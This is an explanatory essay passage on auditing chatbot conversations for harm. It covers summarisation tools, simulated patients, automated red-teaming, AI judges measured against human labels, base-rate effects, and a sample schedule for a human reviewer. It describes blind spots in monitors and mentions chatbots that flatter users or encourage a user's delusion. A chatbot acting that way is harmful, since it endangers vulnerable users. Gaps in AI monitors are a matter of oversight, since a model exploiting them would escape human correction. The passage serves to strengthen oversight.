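Other systems give people summaries in place of conversations. Anthropic's Clio, for example, has a language model summarise each conversation, group similar summaries and describe each group. Analysts can look through the groups without reading anyone's chats. To protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups that contain too few users, so it may also leave out the first few cases of a new harm. A company that relied on such a tool alone could learn about a problem only after it had affected enough people for the group to be shown.

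A company can also test a chatbot on simulated patients. One model plays a user with, say, a growing delusion, and talks to the chatbot for hundreds of turns. This puts no real person at risk, and the company can replay the same patient with every new version. Clinicians or another model then score the chatbot's replies, but these scores are subject to the same disagreement that psychiatrists showed when they rated invented prompts. The simulated patient is also only as realistic as its instructions. A designer in 2024 might not have thought to write a user who emails the support team, gets advice about personalisation settings and carries on.

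In automated red-teaming, one model writes attacks, the target model answers, and a classifier scores the answers so that the attacking model can learn which approaches succeed. The attacking model does the part of the job that troubled some human testers, which was thinking up harms and asking for them. It can also try thousands of variations on an attack in the time a person takes to write one.

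An automated attacker is rewarded only for outputs the classifier recognises as successes, so it gets better at producing those. If the classifier has no category for a chatbot that encourages a delusion, the attacker gets no reward for finding one. It may also settle on one trick that works and repeat it with small changes. Someone needs to read a sample of the successes and failures, and supply new ideas when the attacks become repetitive. Automation also doesn't remove the legal limits on what a company may generate.

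### Who checks the AI reader

Companies can check an AI reader by comparing its judgments with those of people. Sheahan tested three OpenAI models as judges against labels from human experts. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 did better than o1, both at finding real problems without raising false alarms and at judging how severe they were. OpenAI had released o1 only about a year earlier, but it was not good enough for this kind of auditing. AI readers have therefore been improving quickly, and last year's test results may be a poor guide to the readers available today.

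Such a test can still overstate how often a judge's flags will be correct in ordinary traffic. Sheahan's test set contained a larger share of bad behaviour than ordinary traffic does, because it had to include enough cases. Suppose a judge catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of good conversations. If half the conversations in a test are bad, about 95% of its flags will be correct. In ordinary traffic where 1% are bad, only about 15% of the same judge's flags will be correct.

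Overall agreement with human readers is even less informative when harm is rare. If 0.07% of conversations are harmful, a program that marks every conversation as harmless will agree with a perfect human reader 99.93% of the time. A decision-maker who hears that an AI reader agrees with people in 99% of cases should ask how often it agrees on the conversations people marked as harmful.

A person also has to read a random sample of the conversations the AI reader passed, because some may contain harms it missed. The rule of three can be used to decide how many to read. Hidden test items take less work and can check whether software or people catch known harms.

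It also helps if the reader and the system under review don't share faults. Sheahan's test included GPT-5 judging replies from GPT-5. A model that doesn't detect flattery in its own writing may also miss it in the replies it reviews. A second reader from another company would reduce this risk but not remove it, because companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways.

Social media companies face the same choice on a larger scale. Platforms that cut human moderators in 2026 have drawn warnings about what the software will miss. Park and colleagues cite a transparency report from X, which removed more than two million hateful posts and needed human moderators for 99.75% of them. That figure is from 2024, and AI models now understand context far better, so it is weak evidence against using them today.

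A stronger reason to keep some human readers is that the platform needs them to find out how well the software works. If a platform dismisses all its moderators and its count of harmful posts then falls, it can't tell whether there are fewer harmful posts or the software is missing more of them. Checking the software takes far fewer people than reviewing the whole queue. The remaining moderators could read less of the worst material than moderators do now, as long as their employer doesn't fill the time saved with more of it.

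### An illustration: ten hours of reading a week

Suppose a company has software that scans every conversation with its chatbot, and a separate team that handles urgent cases. It also has ten hours a week of a trained reviewer's time to find the software's mistakes. The split of those hours below is an illustration that no study has tested, and the right shares depend on the product.

| What she reads | Hours | Transcripts | Time for each |
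|---|---|---|---|
| Random conversations | 5 | 60 | 5 minutes |
| Flagged conversations | 2 | 24 | 5 minutes |
| Newly discovered kinds of case | 3 | 12 | 15 minutes |

Random conversations get the largest share because nobody else reads them and because they can reveal an unnamed problem before any software is set up to detect it. Fifty of the 60 are new. If a fault such as excessive flattery affects 1% of conversations, she has an 87% chance of seeing at least one example within four weeks (1 − 0.99^200). She can't measure rare harms this way, since one that occurs in 0.07% of conversations would come up about twice a year. The other ten are old transcripts with known labels, which the company mixes in with the dates removed to check whether her standards have drifted. Most of this reading is harmless, so it is also the easiest to bear.

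The flagged conversations get only two hours because another team already works through that queue. Her job is to check how the AI reader sorted them. Each week she reads a random sample of 12 it classified as harmful and 12 it classified as false alarms, without knowing which are which. One week's sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but after three months she will have read about 150 of each. She also scores the severity of the harmful ones from the original text, so the company knows how bad a typical case is.

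The three hours for new cases cover whatever has recently surprised someone, such as a strange email from a user, a tester's complaint, or a group of conversations that an AI judge couldn't explain. She reads these slowly because she doesn't yet know which details matter. By the end she should have a written definition that other people can apply to a random sample. Without this step, the company would keep measuring only the harms it already knew about.

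She should group the distressing material rather than spread it evenly over the week. The flagged and new cases take five hours in total, and the limited survey evidence favours putting them on two days and leaving the other three for random conversations. Two reviewers could also alternate weeks, as long as both score some of the same transcripts.

How she divides her hours should change with events. In the first two weeks after a new model comes out, she might spend seven hours on random conversations, because old flags and categories are least reliable then. If she finds a case in which the chatbot encouraged a suicidal user, she should drop the schedule and look for similar ones. If three months of new cases produce no definition that anyone else can apply, the company should move two of those hours back to random reading and ask whether its testers and support staff are passing on what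 they see.
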